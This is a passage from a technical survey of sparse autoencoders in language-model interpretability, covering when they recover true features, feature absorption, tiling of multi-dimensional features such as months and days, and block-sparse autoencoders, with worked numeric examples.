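In other cases the activation does determine the code, but the encoder fails to recover it. Suppose three features of length one lie at 120° to each other in a plane, and the first two are active with coefficient 1. Only one non-negative code with two active features produces this h. The encoder returns 0.5 and 0.5, because each active feature has a cosine of −0.5 with the other. No other ReLU encoder fixes this. To recover the first feature's coefficient, whether that feature is alone or paired with either of the others, a latent's encoder vector would need an inner product of 1 with that feature and 0 with the other two. But the three features add up to zero, so their inner products with any vector do too. A bias doesn't help, because the latent has to be correct for both large and small coefficients.

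Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the code as S approaches 1. In this limit, nearly every non-zero activation contains a single feature, and ReLU switches off all the other latents as long as no two features have a positive cosine. TopK with a suitable k works even when some cosines are positive. Ordinary sparsity is very far from this limit. For 99% of non-zero activations to contain a single feature, each of 1,000 features can be active on only about one input in 50,000. At S = 0.99, ten of the 1,000 features are active on average, and fewer than one non-zero activation in 2,000 contains exactly one.

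The first version of the paper described extreme sparsity, a sparse activation function and enough latents as necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery. It supported "necessary" with individual counterexamples, which show only that recovery can fail when a condition is not met. One counterexample also contains an arithmetic error: for the coefficients (1, 1, 0), the paper gives the code (1, 0, 0), but the matrix product is (1, 1, −1), which ReLU turns into the correct code. The coefficients (1, 1, 1) do produce the intended failure. The later version, presented at ICLR 2026 as *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, leads with the negative result that SAEs generally shrink or lose features unless the true features are extremely sparse.

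The closed-form result still seems too strong. A ReLU SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions can reconstruct every vector perfectly by using any set of perpendicular axes and their negatives. In the 120° example, four such latents have zero loss, while the true directions plus one unused latent reconstruct the sum of two features at only half its length. The claim that the solution is unique in the sparse limit has a similar problem. If the true features are two opposite pairs, as in one of the earlier toy-model solutions, four latents rotated by 45° also have zero loss. An L1 penalty or a limit of one active latent would rule out the rotated solution, but the theorem for ReLU requires neither. The proof of the closed form shows only that the reconstruction errors average to zero, and the uniqueness proof works through only the case of two perpendicular features.

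### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Ideally, training would minimise ‖z − a‖², the error in the code. Since z is unknown, the SAE minimises the error in h instead. At E = Aᵀ, the two losses differ by

‖h − ĥ‖² − ‖z − a‖² = (z − a)ᵀ(AᵀA − I)(z − a)

In the example with coefficients 0.7, 1 and 0.4, the error in h is zero and the error in the code is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Cui and colleagues try to narrow the gap between these errors by multiplying each coordinate of the reconstruction error by a weight, which replaces AᵀA with AᵀΓ²A for a diagonal matrix Γ. They give more weight to coordinates that mix fewer features, using variance as a proxy because the features are unknown.

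Weights can't eliminate the gap in general, because AᵀΓ²A has rank at most d and so can't equal the F × F identity when F exceeds d. In the example, the weights make no difference because the errors in the second and third coefficients cancel before any weight applies.

On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAE recovered the true coefficients more accurately when many features were active, at a similar reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised the average automated interpretability score across 12 layers from 76.1% to 79.8%, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points per layer. The synthetic result is better evidence of recovery, because Heap and colleagues found that such scores can be nearly as high for SAEs trained on random networks.

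### Different dictionaries with the same loss

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to differ. Their theory also covers transcoders, which predict a network component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once. They too assume extreme sparsity, so the loss splits into one term per feature. For an SAE, this approximate loss is zero exactly when

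vᵢ = Dφ(Evᵢ)  for every true feature vᵢ

The condition requires the SAE to reconstruct each feature, but the SAE can use more than one latent to do so. When latents outnumber features, many pairs of decoder D and encoder E satisfy the condition. In an example from Tang and colleagues with four known features, the trained SAE's encoder directions matched none of the features, but its loss was almost zero because the decoder directions had rotated to compensate.

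TopK does not prevent this when k is larger than the number of features an input needs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves it for data that lie on a single line, along a unit vector v. Tilt v by an angle θ to either side to obtain two directions, d₊ and d₋. Then

v = (d₊ + d₋) / (2 cos θ)

so an SAE with k = 2 can reconstruct the data perfectly for any θ below 90°. At 80°, both directions have a cosine of only 0.17 with v. If a second SAE tilts v towards a different perpendicular direction, its active directions have a cosine of 0.03 with those of the first. The two perfect SAEs then have almost nothing in common. An L1 penalty would favour v itself, which needs a coefficient of 1 where the tilted pair needs two of 2.88. TopK is indifferent to the size of coefficients. A TopK SAE with 40 active latents may have the same freedom on any token whose activation needs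 fewer.

### When the loss favours the wrong features

Sparsity penalties break some of these ties but can also favour a wrong dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a common example, feature absorption, in which a broad latent fails to activate on some inputs that contain its feature because a narrower latent has taken over the broad direction. For example, the true code for a text about border collies might contain a dog feature and a border collie feature. If the two are perpendicular and both have coefficient 1, the SAE can represent their sum with one latent instead:

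| Code for the border collie text | Active latents | L1 penalty, without λ | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and border collie separately | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One latent along their sum | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The codes for other dogs stay the same, so the dictionary with absorption has the lower L1 loss. Under TopK, absorption frees a latent to reduce some other error. *C2R* (2026) proves that both L1 and TopK sparsity favour splitting or absorption over the true decomposition at equal reconstruction. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, unlike the jazz and music ambiguity described above.

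A strong penalty can also favour dropping narrow features altogether. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a loss that charges λ for every active latent. Each child feature consists of a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. When k children are active, separate child latents give a penalty of λk and no error, while the parent alone gives a penalty of λ and an error of α²k. The parent alone therefore has the lower loss when λ > α²k/(k − 1). For two active children with α = 0.5, this requires λ > 0.5. Dalili and Mahdavi show that the L1 penalty can also favour extra directions inside the subspace of a multi-dimensional feature.

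### Where training stops

Even if the true dictionary had the lowest loss, gradient descent might not reach it. Tang and colleagues analyse this problem using biconvexity. A function of two sets of variables is biconvex if it is convex, or bowl-shaped, in each set when the other is fixed. For example, with one latent and one-dimensional data, the loss (1 − DE)² is convex in D for fixed E and in E for fixed D, but not in both together. The weights D = E = 1 and D = E = −1 both give zero loss, but their midpoint, D = E = 0, gives a loss of 1.

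Under the extreme-sparsity approximation, the SAE loss is biconvex within each region of parameter space where every feature keeps activating the same latents. When the encoder changes enough to switch a latent on or off for some feature, the parameters enter another such region. Training can stop at a partial minimum, where no change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone lowers the loss within the current region.

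Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, of which at most one may be active. The first latent has encoder vector (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½). The second has zeros for both. Each feature gives the first latent an activation of 1, so the SAE reconstructs both features as (½, ½), for a total loss of 1. Changing only the first latent's decoder direction, or only its activations, cannot lower this loss. The second latent is dead, meaning it is never active, so it gets no gradient that could bring it into use.

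Tang and colleagues prove that such partial minima exist for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce, provided each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. Hierarchies supply natural groupings. For example, if one latent can respond to four dog breeds, another encoder can give one breed its own latent and leave the other three together. Tang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of absorption.

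A partial minimum doesn't necessarily trap gradient descent, which updates both matrices at once. In the one-latent example, D = E = 0 is a partial minimum with a loss of 1, but moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.98. So we can't infer from the theorem how often real training gets stuck. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, reinitialising dead latents after 5,000 of 30,000 training steps lowered the final loss, which suggests that some latents had been stuck. We can't conclude from the lower loss that the revived latents found true features.

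In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with up to eight features active on average. Some datasets included features that were active only when a parent feature was. In theory, the best solution merges such a feature with its parent. In 200 runs, no SAE recovered the full dictionary or merged a nested pair.

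The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly with directions that were mostly wrong. The median cosine between a true feature and its best match averaged 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, and the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. At the setting with the best alignment, doubling the training time raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729. At another setting, doubling the number of latents raised it from 0.572 to 0.712, but on average only 3.6% of features had their own match with a cosine of at least 0.95.

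The encoder may account for part of this failure. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in absolute value, so eight active features with coefficients between 1 and 2 add noise of roughly 0.5 to every latent's input. Even with the true directions and an activation threshold of 1, about eight of the 248 inactive features would appear active by chance. The true dictionary would therefore still produce poor codes, and the loss depends on the dictionary and the encoder together.

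### Anchoring some directions

Tang and colleagues propose reducing the ambiguity with feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls a few encoder and decoder directions towards features already known. They tested it on the Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic dataset with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, where each feature is absent from 99% of inputs. Every model had 16,000 latents. A feature counts as recovered if its similarity to the closest encoder direction exceeds a threshold.

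| Model | Recovered without anchors | With anchors | Active latents without anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 2,787 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 1,572 |
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 87.6% | 54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 89.4% | 65 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.7% | 87.3% | 59 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% | 51 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% | 83 |

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs, and the Matryoshka SAE adds up reconstruction errors at several sparsity levels. The choice of model matters far more here than anchoring, which adds at most 4.6 percentage points. The ReLU SAE uses thousands of latents when about ten features are active, much like the dense codes in Plascencia's experiment. TopK recovers most features even though each input contains far more than one, so good recovery in practice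 doesn't require the extreme sparsity in the theorems.

Anchoring has a larger effect on embeddings from the image model CLIP. Tang and colleagues treated the mean embedding of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a true feature and anchored 30 of them. Recovery in a TopK SAE rose from 0% to 24.1%, well above the 3% of classes that were anchored. However, the means of similar classes may lie close together, so one anchored latent could count as a match for several classes. There is also no independent evidence that CLIP uses class means as features. The experiment shows that anchors can steer an SAE towards chosen directions, which is useful if those directions are the true features.

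### Recovering a direction and recovering when it is active

The benchmark scores only directions. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, the set of inputs on which it is active, and shows that in general neither implies the other. A dog latent can have exactly the right decoder direction and still be inactive on border collies. The jazz latent described earlier can have the right activation pattern but the wrong direction, so it could detect jazz in new text but would be unreliable for steering the model.

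The trained optimum and the true features coincide under certain conditions. One is single-feature event dominance, which roughly means that a single feature accounts for most of the inputs that push a latent over its threshold. Those inputs then reveal both the feature's direction and when it occurs. Another is that the features form a regular simplex, meaning they are all equally far apart, like the three directions at 120°. A feature that occurs alone then gives every other latent a negative input, so only its own latent activates.

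When such conditions don't hold, the sparse-reconstruction objective can favour directions that reduce error without matching any feature. In the paper's model, the objective itself produces merging and splitting. Absorption and differences between random seeds arise step by step, because the first directions chosen change the error that remains for later ones.

A ReLU encoder adds a further limit, because each latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, and only one is active at a time, with a coefficient between 1 and 2. The data lie on three separate lines, so the directions and codes are clear. But the diagonal feature can produce the point (1, 1), which is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), points produced by the other two features. A ReLU latent that is inactive at both of those points must also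 be inactive at (1, 1), so no ReLU latent can detect the diagonal feature without also responding to at least one of the others. A TopK encoder with k = 1 can, because it compares the latents with each other. At (1, 1), the diagonal latent receives 1.41 and the others receive 1.

### What more data can cure

More data help when the sample misrepresents the distribution. Two features might always occur together in a small collection of text but sometimes occur separately in a larger one, and a rare feature might have too few examples for the SAE to estimate its direction. If two features always occur together in one kind of text, more of it won't help, and the SAE needs different text in which they occur separately.

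Even with unlimited data, the training objective favors absorption because the border collie code has a lower loss on every text about border collies, so avoiding absorption requires a different objective. Similarly, a ReLU latent can't detect the diagonal feature however many examples it is trained on, but a different encoder can. The tilted directions that reconstruct a single line remain equally good however many points lie on the line, so choosing between them requires a further preference, such as an L1 penalty, or outside information, such as an anchor. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the missed features in Plascencia's experiment, because the SAEs also reconstructed fresh samples almost perfectly. When features cancel within an activation, as with the coefficients 0.7, 1 and 0.4, neither more data nor a better SAE can recover the code from that activation alone.

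## How single-direction dictionaries divide a multi-dimensional feature

The failures described so far concern features that each have one true direction. A feature can also vary within a plane or a larger subspace, as the months do in Mistral-7B. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) dispute the part of the linear representation hypothesis that claims every representation lies along a line. They searched language models for features that need several dimensions. One example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

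Two directions would be enough to span the month plane, but trained SAEs seem to use many more. In a published SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that were active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name but on fewer than 1% of background tokens. Twelve of these each made the largest contribution at some point on the ring, but together they supplied only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on month names. Some of the 77 may represent something narrower than the calendar, such as a single month, but the ring can't be recovered from any one of them.

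### How many directions one feature needs

Suppose an SAE can use at most k latents to reconstruct each point of a feature. Dalili and Mahdavi define the k-sparse covering number as the smallest N for which some set of N unit decoder directions can reconstruct every point of feature i with norm t to within an error ε, meaning that each point lies within ε of the span of at most k of those directions.

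If k is at least dᵢ, the dimension of the feature subspace, then dᵢ perpendicular directions reconstruct everything perfectly. If k is smaller, then

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((dᵢ−k)/k)

where C depends on dᵢ, k and how much of the sphere of radius t the feature fills. The number of directions therefore grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band. The band's share of the sphere is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(dᵢ−k). With N directions there are at most kNᵏ ways to choose up to k of them, so the bands together cover at most a constant times Nᵏ(ε/t)^(dᵢ−k) of the sphere. They must cover the part of the sphere that the feature fills, which has a fixed area. Solving for N gives the bound.

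For a circle, we can count the required directions exactly. Suppose only one direction can be active at a time, with a positive or negative coefficient, and the allowed error is 10% of the radius. A line through the centre is close enough to points up to 5.7° away from it, on both sides and at both ends, so it covers about 23° of the circle. Covering the whole circle therefore takes 16 lines, or 158 if the allowed error is 1%. If two directions can be active at once, two perpendicular directions are enough to represent every point with no error. A standard SAE needs four latents for these two axes, one for each sign of each axis.

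The number of directions that may be active at once matters more in higher dimensions. For a four-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 8 if one direction may be active, by 2 if two may be active, and by 1.26 if three may be active. If four may be active, no extra directions are needed.

The bound applies only when the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its subspace. An arc of a circle in a plane meets this condition, but a curve that winds through ten dimensions does not. Any curve of fixed length can be covered by a number of lines proportional to 1/ε, whatever the dimension of its subspace.

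The bound also applies only when the SAE uses fewer than dᵢ latents for the feature. An SAE with 40 active latents could easily use two for the months. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations with several features, but this version requires fewer than dᵢ active latents in total, and the allowed error grows from ε to ε + η + μst, where η is the size of the noise, s is the number of active features and μ is their largest overlap. With five active features and an overlap of 0.1, the last term alone is half the feature's norm, which makes the bound much weaker.

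Dalili and Mahdavi tested the case k = 1 on GPT-2. They took 726 SAE reconstructions of words for times and dates, which needed ten dimensions to capture 90% of their variance, and approximated each with one scaled decoder direction chosen from N. The largest relative error fell only slowly as N grew. In ten dimensions, the bound would require 512 times as many directions to halve the error. But the test allowed only one direction per reconstruction, so the result doesn't show that the SAE itself represents each date with a single latent.

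### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

Even when the budget allows a basis, the training objective may favour a larger set of directions. Dalili and Mahdavi analyse the loss

½‖h − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

and give every input the best possible code a, regardless of what an encoder would compute. Suppose the feature fills a circle of radius 1 and λ is 0.2. The table shows the loss for the point at 45° between the two axes, (0.71, 0.71).

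| Dictionary | Best code | Half the squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | 0.51 on each axis | 0.040 | 0.203 | 0.243 |
| Two axes and the diagonal | 0.80 on the diagonal | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.180 |

Adding the diagonal lowers the loss because one coefficient along the sum incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate coefficients, as in the border collie example. It does not let the dictionary represent anything new.

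The same argument works for any direction in the subspace other than an axis. The L1 penalty shrinks each active coefficient by λ, so the basis leaves an error of λ along each axis, here (0.2, 0.2). Giving a new direction a small coefficient a lowers the reconstruction term by about a times the direction's inner product with this error and adds aλ to the penalty, so the loss falls whenever the inner product exceeds λ. For the diagonal, the inner product is 0.28, which exceeds λ = 0.2. For a unit direction with coordinates c₁, c₂, …, it is λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …) on inputs with matching signs, and the sum exceeds 1 unless the direction is an axis. On all other inputs the new coefficient can stay at zero. The proof requires λ < t/√dᵢ, so that some inputs have nonzero coefficients on every axis.

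With the two axes as the dictionary, the loss averages about 0.216 over the circle. No dictionary can bring the loss of any point below 0.18, the value for a point that lies exactly along a decoder direction. Extra directions can therefore remove at most a sixth of the average loss, and removing that much would take a direction for every point on the circle.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when an SAE has spare latents, a dictionary made of a basis and copies of its directions is not even a local minimum. Turning one of the copies towards the diagonal, even by an arbitrarily small angle, lowers the average loss. The original basis stays in place, so the loss does not rise on any input.

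These results concern one feature spread uniformly over a sphere, and they assume optimal codes. A one-pass encoder might be unable to compute the codes that make an extra direction worthwhile. The results also don't cover TopK, and Dalili and Mahdavi state that their analysis does not show that TopK training must end in a fragmented dictionary.

### Counting latents in synthetic data

To study TopK SAEs, Dalili and Mahdavi generated 768-dimensional activations from 256 features, each with a known subspace of one to 16 dimensions. Each input contained four features and a little noise. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, with either 64 or 32 active per input. For each feature, they projected each latent's contribution onto the feature's subspace and counted the latents that made up 90% of the total squared length.

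| Dimension of the feature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per feature, 64 active | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Latents per feature, 32 active | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Explained variance, 64 active | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Explained variance, 32 active | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

With 64 active latents, the counts are close to twice the dimension, as expected from a basis with a positive and a negative latent for each dimension, so there is little evidence of further splitting. With 32 active latents, the same holds up to 12 dimensions. At 16 dimensions, the count jumps to 646.8 and the explained variance falls to 47.1%, because an input with four such features would need 64 active latents for a basis representation and only 32 are available.

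That jump probably overstates how finely the SAE divides the feature. If the subspaces point in random directions, a latent that belongs to another feature has about 2% of its squared length (16/768) inside a given 16-dimensional subspace, so three other active features contribute about 6% of a typical feature's squared norm. When the SAE reconstructs the feature well, this stray contribution falls within the 10% that the count leaves out. When the SAE recovers only 47% of the variance, the stray contribution makes up about 12% of the total, and the count must include latents that serve other features. The fall in explained variance is the firmer result. When the budget is tight, a TopK SAE's reconstruction of its largest features deteriorates first.

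Dalili and Mahdavi observed splitting even in SAEs with more active latents than a basis requires. They trained SAEs with 256 latents on a circle, a sphere and a helix, which span two or three dimensions. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had four active latents, but their latents still specialised in local regions. Neither the covering bound nor the L1 theorem accounts for this. It fits the earlier example of data on a single line, where many perfect dictionaries are possible when an SAE has more active latents than it needs.

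The decoder directions of published SAEs provide weaker evidence. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar directions into clusters, then divided the number of directions in each cluster by the number of dimensions that captured 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. Mutually perpendicular directions would score at least 1.25, so the redundancy is moderate.

### When a few directions can hold a whole feature

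The L1 theorem describes which dictionaries have lower loss, but a compact dictionary may still exist. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) gives conditions under which a standard SAE could represent a feature compactly. The paper considers manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces, such as rings and helices), each lying in a subspace of dᵢ dimensions. An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed set of at most dᵢ latents reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a small error.

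The theorem assumes that dᵢ of the decoder directions span the manifold's subspace, that the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2dᵢ − 1), and that the reconstruction error is small. Under these assumptions, those dᵢ directions capture the manifold if orthogonal matching pursuit computes the codes in place of the trained encoder. In the proof, the cosine bound keeps the activations of all other latents near zero, so leaving them out adds little error.

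For a plane, the theorem requires cosines below 1/3. Among any three different lines in a plane, two are at most 60° apart and so have a cosine of at least 0.5. The theorem therefore covers only dictionaries with no extra directions in the plane. It also excludes the opposite pairs that non-negative activations require. This makes it compatible with the result of Dalili and Mahdavi. A compact dictionary can represent the feature, but an L1 penalty can favor moving away from it during training.

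Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two alternatives to capture, shattering and dilution. Both are forms of tiling, in which latents detect particular regions of the manifold. In shattering, different latents cover different stretches of the manifold and are rarely active together. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap heavily, but no small set accounts for the whole manifold.

To test when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with four present in each input, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active. Capture was best at around four active latents and declined on either side, with dilution at the high end. This optimum is surprisingly low, because the manifolds span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so a full basis for four of them would take more than ten active latents. The scores may therefore indicate only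 where a fixed small set of latents does best, not that the set represents the manifolds fully.

Bhalla and colleagues collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B for nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. For several of these, moving an activation along the concept's manifold changed the model's predictions smoothly, for example from "cold" towards "hot", so the manifold's shape affects the output. They then trained five types of SAE and measured how much of each manifold the best few latents could reconstruct. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace. Some excess is unavoidable, because non-negative activations can need two latents per dimension, but they conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime.

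Each latent for the days of the week tended to respond to a particular day. For years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit and others that depended on the decade. The digit latents, which were active once every ten years, are harder to dismiss as fragments of a multi-dimensional feature, because the final digit of a year is a reasonable feature in its own right.

If latents tile a manifold, a user has to find out which ones belong together. Comparing decoder directions doesn't work well, since two latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, with a cosine of zero. Bhalla and colleagues instead used joint activity, fitting an Ising model that gives each pair of latents a coupling after allowing for how often each is active and for the influence of the others. A positive coupling means that two latents tend to be active together, as in capture, and a negative one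 means that they exclude each other, as in shattering. Both the couplings and the simpler rate of joint activation clearly separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, while decoder cosines failed to. On a larger scale, the method also found an unanticipated candidate group related to measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as a workaround, because many latents respond to several things at once, which makes the groups harder to distinguish.

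### Do common features crowd out rare ones?

Latents that tile one feature are not available for another. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocation. They assume that the feature subspaces are perpendicular and that each latent serves only one feature. The loss is then

Σᵢ pᵢL(nᵢ),  with Σᵢ nᵢ = m

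where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ the number of latents assigned to it, L(nᵢ) the remaining loss on it, and m the size of the SAE. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, each needs one latent, and an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features.

For features that can absorb more latents, let the frequency of the i-th most common feature be proportional to i^−(1+α) and the loss L(n) to n^−β. At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, so nᵢ is proportional to i^−γ with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). If α < β, then γ is below 1 and the number of features found grows in proportion to m. If β < α, the most common features take a fixed share of all latents, however large the SAE becomes, and the number of features found grows only as

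m^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds about five times as many features. Even a single tileable feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature could absorb extra latents, and an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues estimated α roughly by ranking latents by how often they are active in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, which they took to mean that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. But their model sets the exponent to −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative and place the SAEs in the harmless regime. Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies, because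 splitting and absorption change how often latents are active.

Experiments on single synthetic features give a rough idea of β. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty divided a circle among dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. All points in these experiments had the same norm. When Michaud and colleagues let the norm vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2dᵢ latents, enough to represent each basis vector and its negative. They consider varying norms more realistic, since the strength of a feature usually varies, and they consider this result the strongest argument that manifolds do not harm scaling.

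This plateau seems to conflict with the L1 theorem. With optimal codes, extra directions lower the loss at every sufficiently large norm, so they also lower it when norms vary. The encoder may explain the difference. For example, a ReLU latent with an encoder vector of length one and a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26° of its direction on points of norm 1. On points of norm 2 it is active within 63°, and on points of norm 0.5 it is never active. The range of angles it covers therefore depends on the norm. TopK selects latents by comparing them with each other, so without biases its choice depends only on the angle. Bhalla and colleagues observed TopK latents dividing the space around the days of the week by angle. Michaud and colleagues found the plateau with ReLU and JumpReLU but didn't test TopK, so their reassuring result may not hold for it.

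They also looked for signs of tiling in real SAEs, where many latents on one low-dimensional feature should have very similar decoder directions. In Gemma Scope, few latents had a close neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were dead. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had a larger share of close neighbours, possibly because of simple duplicates. This check works well for latents crowded on a circle but poorly for those crowded on a sphere in many dimensions. Ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions would typically be about 20° from their nearest neighbours, a cosine of only 0.94.

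## How a block decoder recovers a whole subspace

Bhalla and colleagues had to sort the latents of a trained SAE to find which ones described the same manifold. Dalili and Mahdavi build the groups into the SAE before training. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) divides its latents into K blocks of r latents and switches each block on or off as a whole, so one block can span a plane or a larger subspace.

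### From single latents to blocks

SASA reconstructs an activation vector h in three steps:

1. Each encoder block Eₖ, an r × d matrix, turns h into a code of r numbers, Eₖh.
2. A gate compares the lengths ‖Eₖh‖, keeps the s blocks with the longest codes and sets all other codes to zero.
3. Each selected block multiplies its code by its decoder block Dₖ, a d × r matrix. The sum of the results is the reconstruction ĥ.

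The numbers in a selected code can be positive or negative, so a plane takes two latents instead of the four that a standard SAE needs. For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi mainly used 4,096 blocks of six latents, with 20 blocks (120 latents) active per token. For Mistral-7B, they used 4,096 blocks of eight latents, with ten blocks active.

An active block is a small linear autoencoder. It multiplies h by the block map Wₖ = DₖEₖ, and training minimises

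average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ ‖Wₖ‖∗

The nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of W. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero, and the penalty can lower the rank because it pushes weak singular values all the way to zero. Let m be the mean square of the inputs along one direction, and let w be the singular value with which the block reproduces that direction. The direction then adds

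m(1 − w)² + λw

to the loss. This is smallest at w = 1 − λ/(2m), or at w = 0 if m is below λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a direction with m = 0.5 keeps a singular value of 0.9, while a direction with m = 0.04 gets none. A squared penalty, λw², would only shrink the weaker singular value to 0.29.

The nuclear norm is related to weight decay, since ‖W‖∗ is the smallest value of ½(‖D‖² + ‖E‖²) among pairs with DE = W. In the one-latent example from Kunin and colleagues, weight decay with λ = 1 lowered the product of the two weights to 0.75. A nuclear-norm penalty with λ = 2 lowers it to the same value. Unlike weight decay, the nuclear-norm penalty doesn't constrain how the product is split between decoder and encoder, so it doesn't determine the coordinates inside a block.

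### Block sparsity in earlier work

Signal-processing researchers studied block sparsity long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *Block-Sparsity* (2008), Eldar and Bölcskei considered signals whose non-zero coefficients occur in clusters, and asked when one can find those coefficients given the dictionary. Their block version of orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly adds the block that best matches the part of the signal not yet explained. If the blocks overlap little enough, the algorithm recovers a signal of k blocks in at most k steps. With Kuppinger, they proved in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009) that a simpler variant, block matching pursuit, converges exponentially under the same condition.

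That condition also guarantees recovery by minimising the sum of the block lengths, Σₖ‖aₖ‖, which replaces the L1 penalty and removes the incentive described above to add directions. For example, the point (0.71, 0.71) on the unit circle has an L1 penalty of 1.41 when coded with the two axes and 1 when coded with a direction along the diagonal, but its code has length 1 in both cases.

Grouping coefficients into blocks can also strengthen the recovery guarantee. Suppose each block has four perpendicular directions. Directions from different blocks have a cosine of 0.05 in absolute value, and unit vectors in the subspaces of different blocks have a cosine of at most 0.1. With μ = 0.05, the condition s < ½(1 + 1/μ) guarantees recovery of up to ten active coefficients, enough for two full blocks. Applied to blocks with μ = 0.1, the same condition guarantees recovery of up to five active blocks,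 or 20 coefficients.

An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues, 2021) studies an autoencoder that learns a dictionary made of blocks and uses the transposed decoder as its encoder. Its activation function, a group version of ReLU, shortens each block's code by λ and sets codes shorter than λ to zero. With λ = 1, the code (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4 and the same direction. Subtracting 1 from each number would give (2, 3) and change the direction.

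Theodosis and colleagues prove that this autoencoder activates exactly the right blocks, and that gradient descent on unlimited data brings the dictionary into a neighbourhood of the true one. The proof requires training to start close to the true dictionary, the columns within each block to stay orthogonal, and the number of active blocks to be at most the logarithm of the input dimension. The result therefore describes the last stretch of training, not how a randomly initialised network would get near the right subspaces.

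### The recovery theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi ask which solution has the lowest loss, wherever training starts. They consider a single feature whose activations lie uniformly on a sphere of radius t in a subspace of dimension dᵢ, which is at least 2. One block may be active at a time, each block has at least dᵢ latents, and the penalty satisfies 0 < λ < t²/dᵢ. Under these conditions, every global minimum uses the same block for all inputs (apart from a set of probability zero), and the map of that block is

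W = (1 − λdᵢ/(2t²)) P

where P is the projector onto the feature subspace. All other block maps are zero.

For a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, the formula gives W = 0.9P. The block shrinks every point to 90% of its length, which gives a squared error of 0.01. Its two singular values of 0.9 add a penalty of 0.18, so the loss is 0.19. Perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0.20, all from the penalty. 0.8P also has a loss of 0.20, with an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.16.

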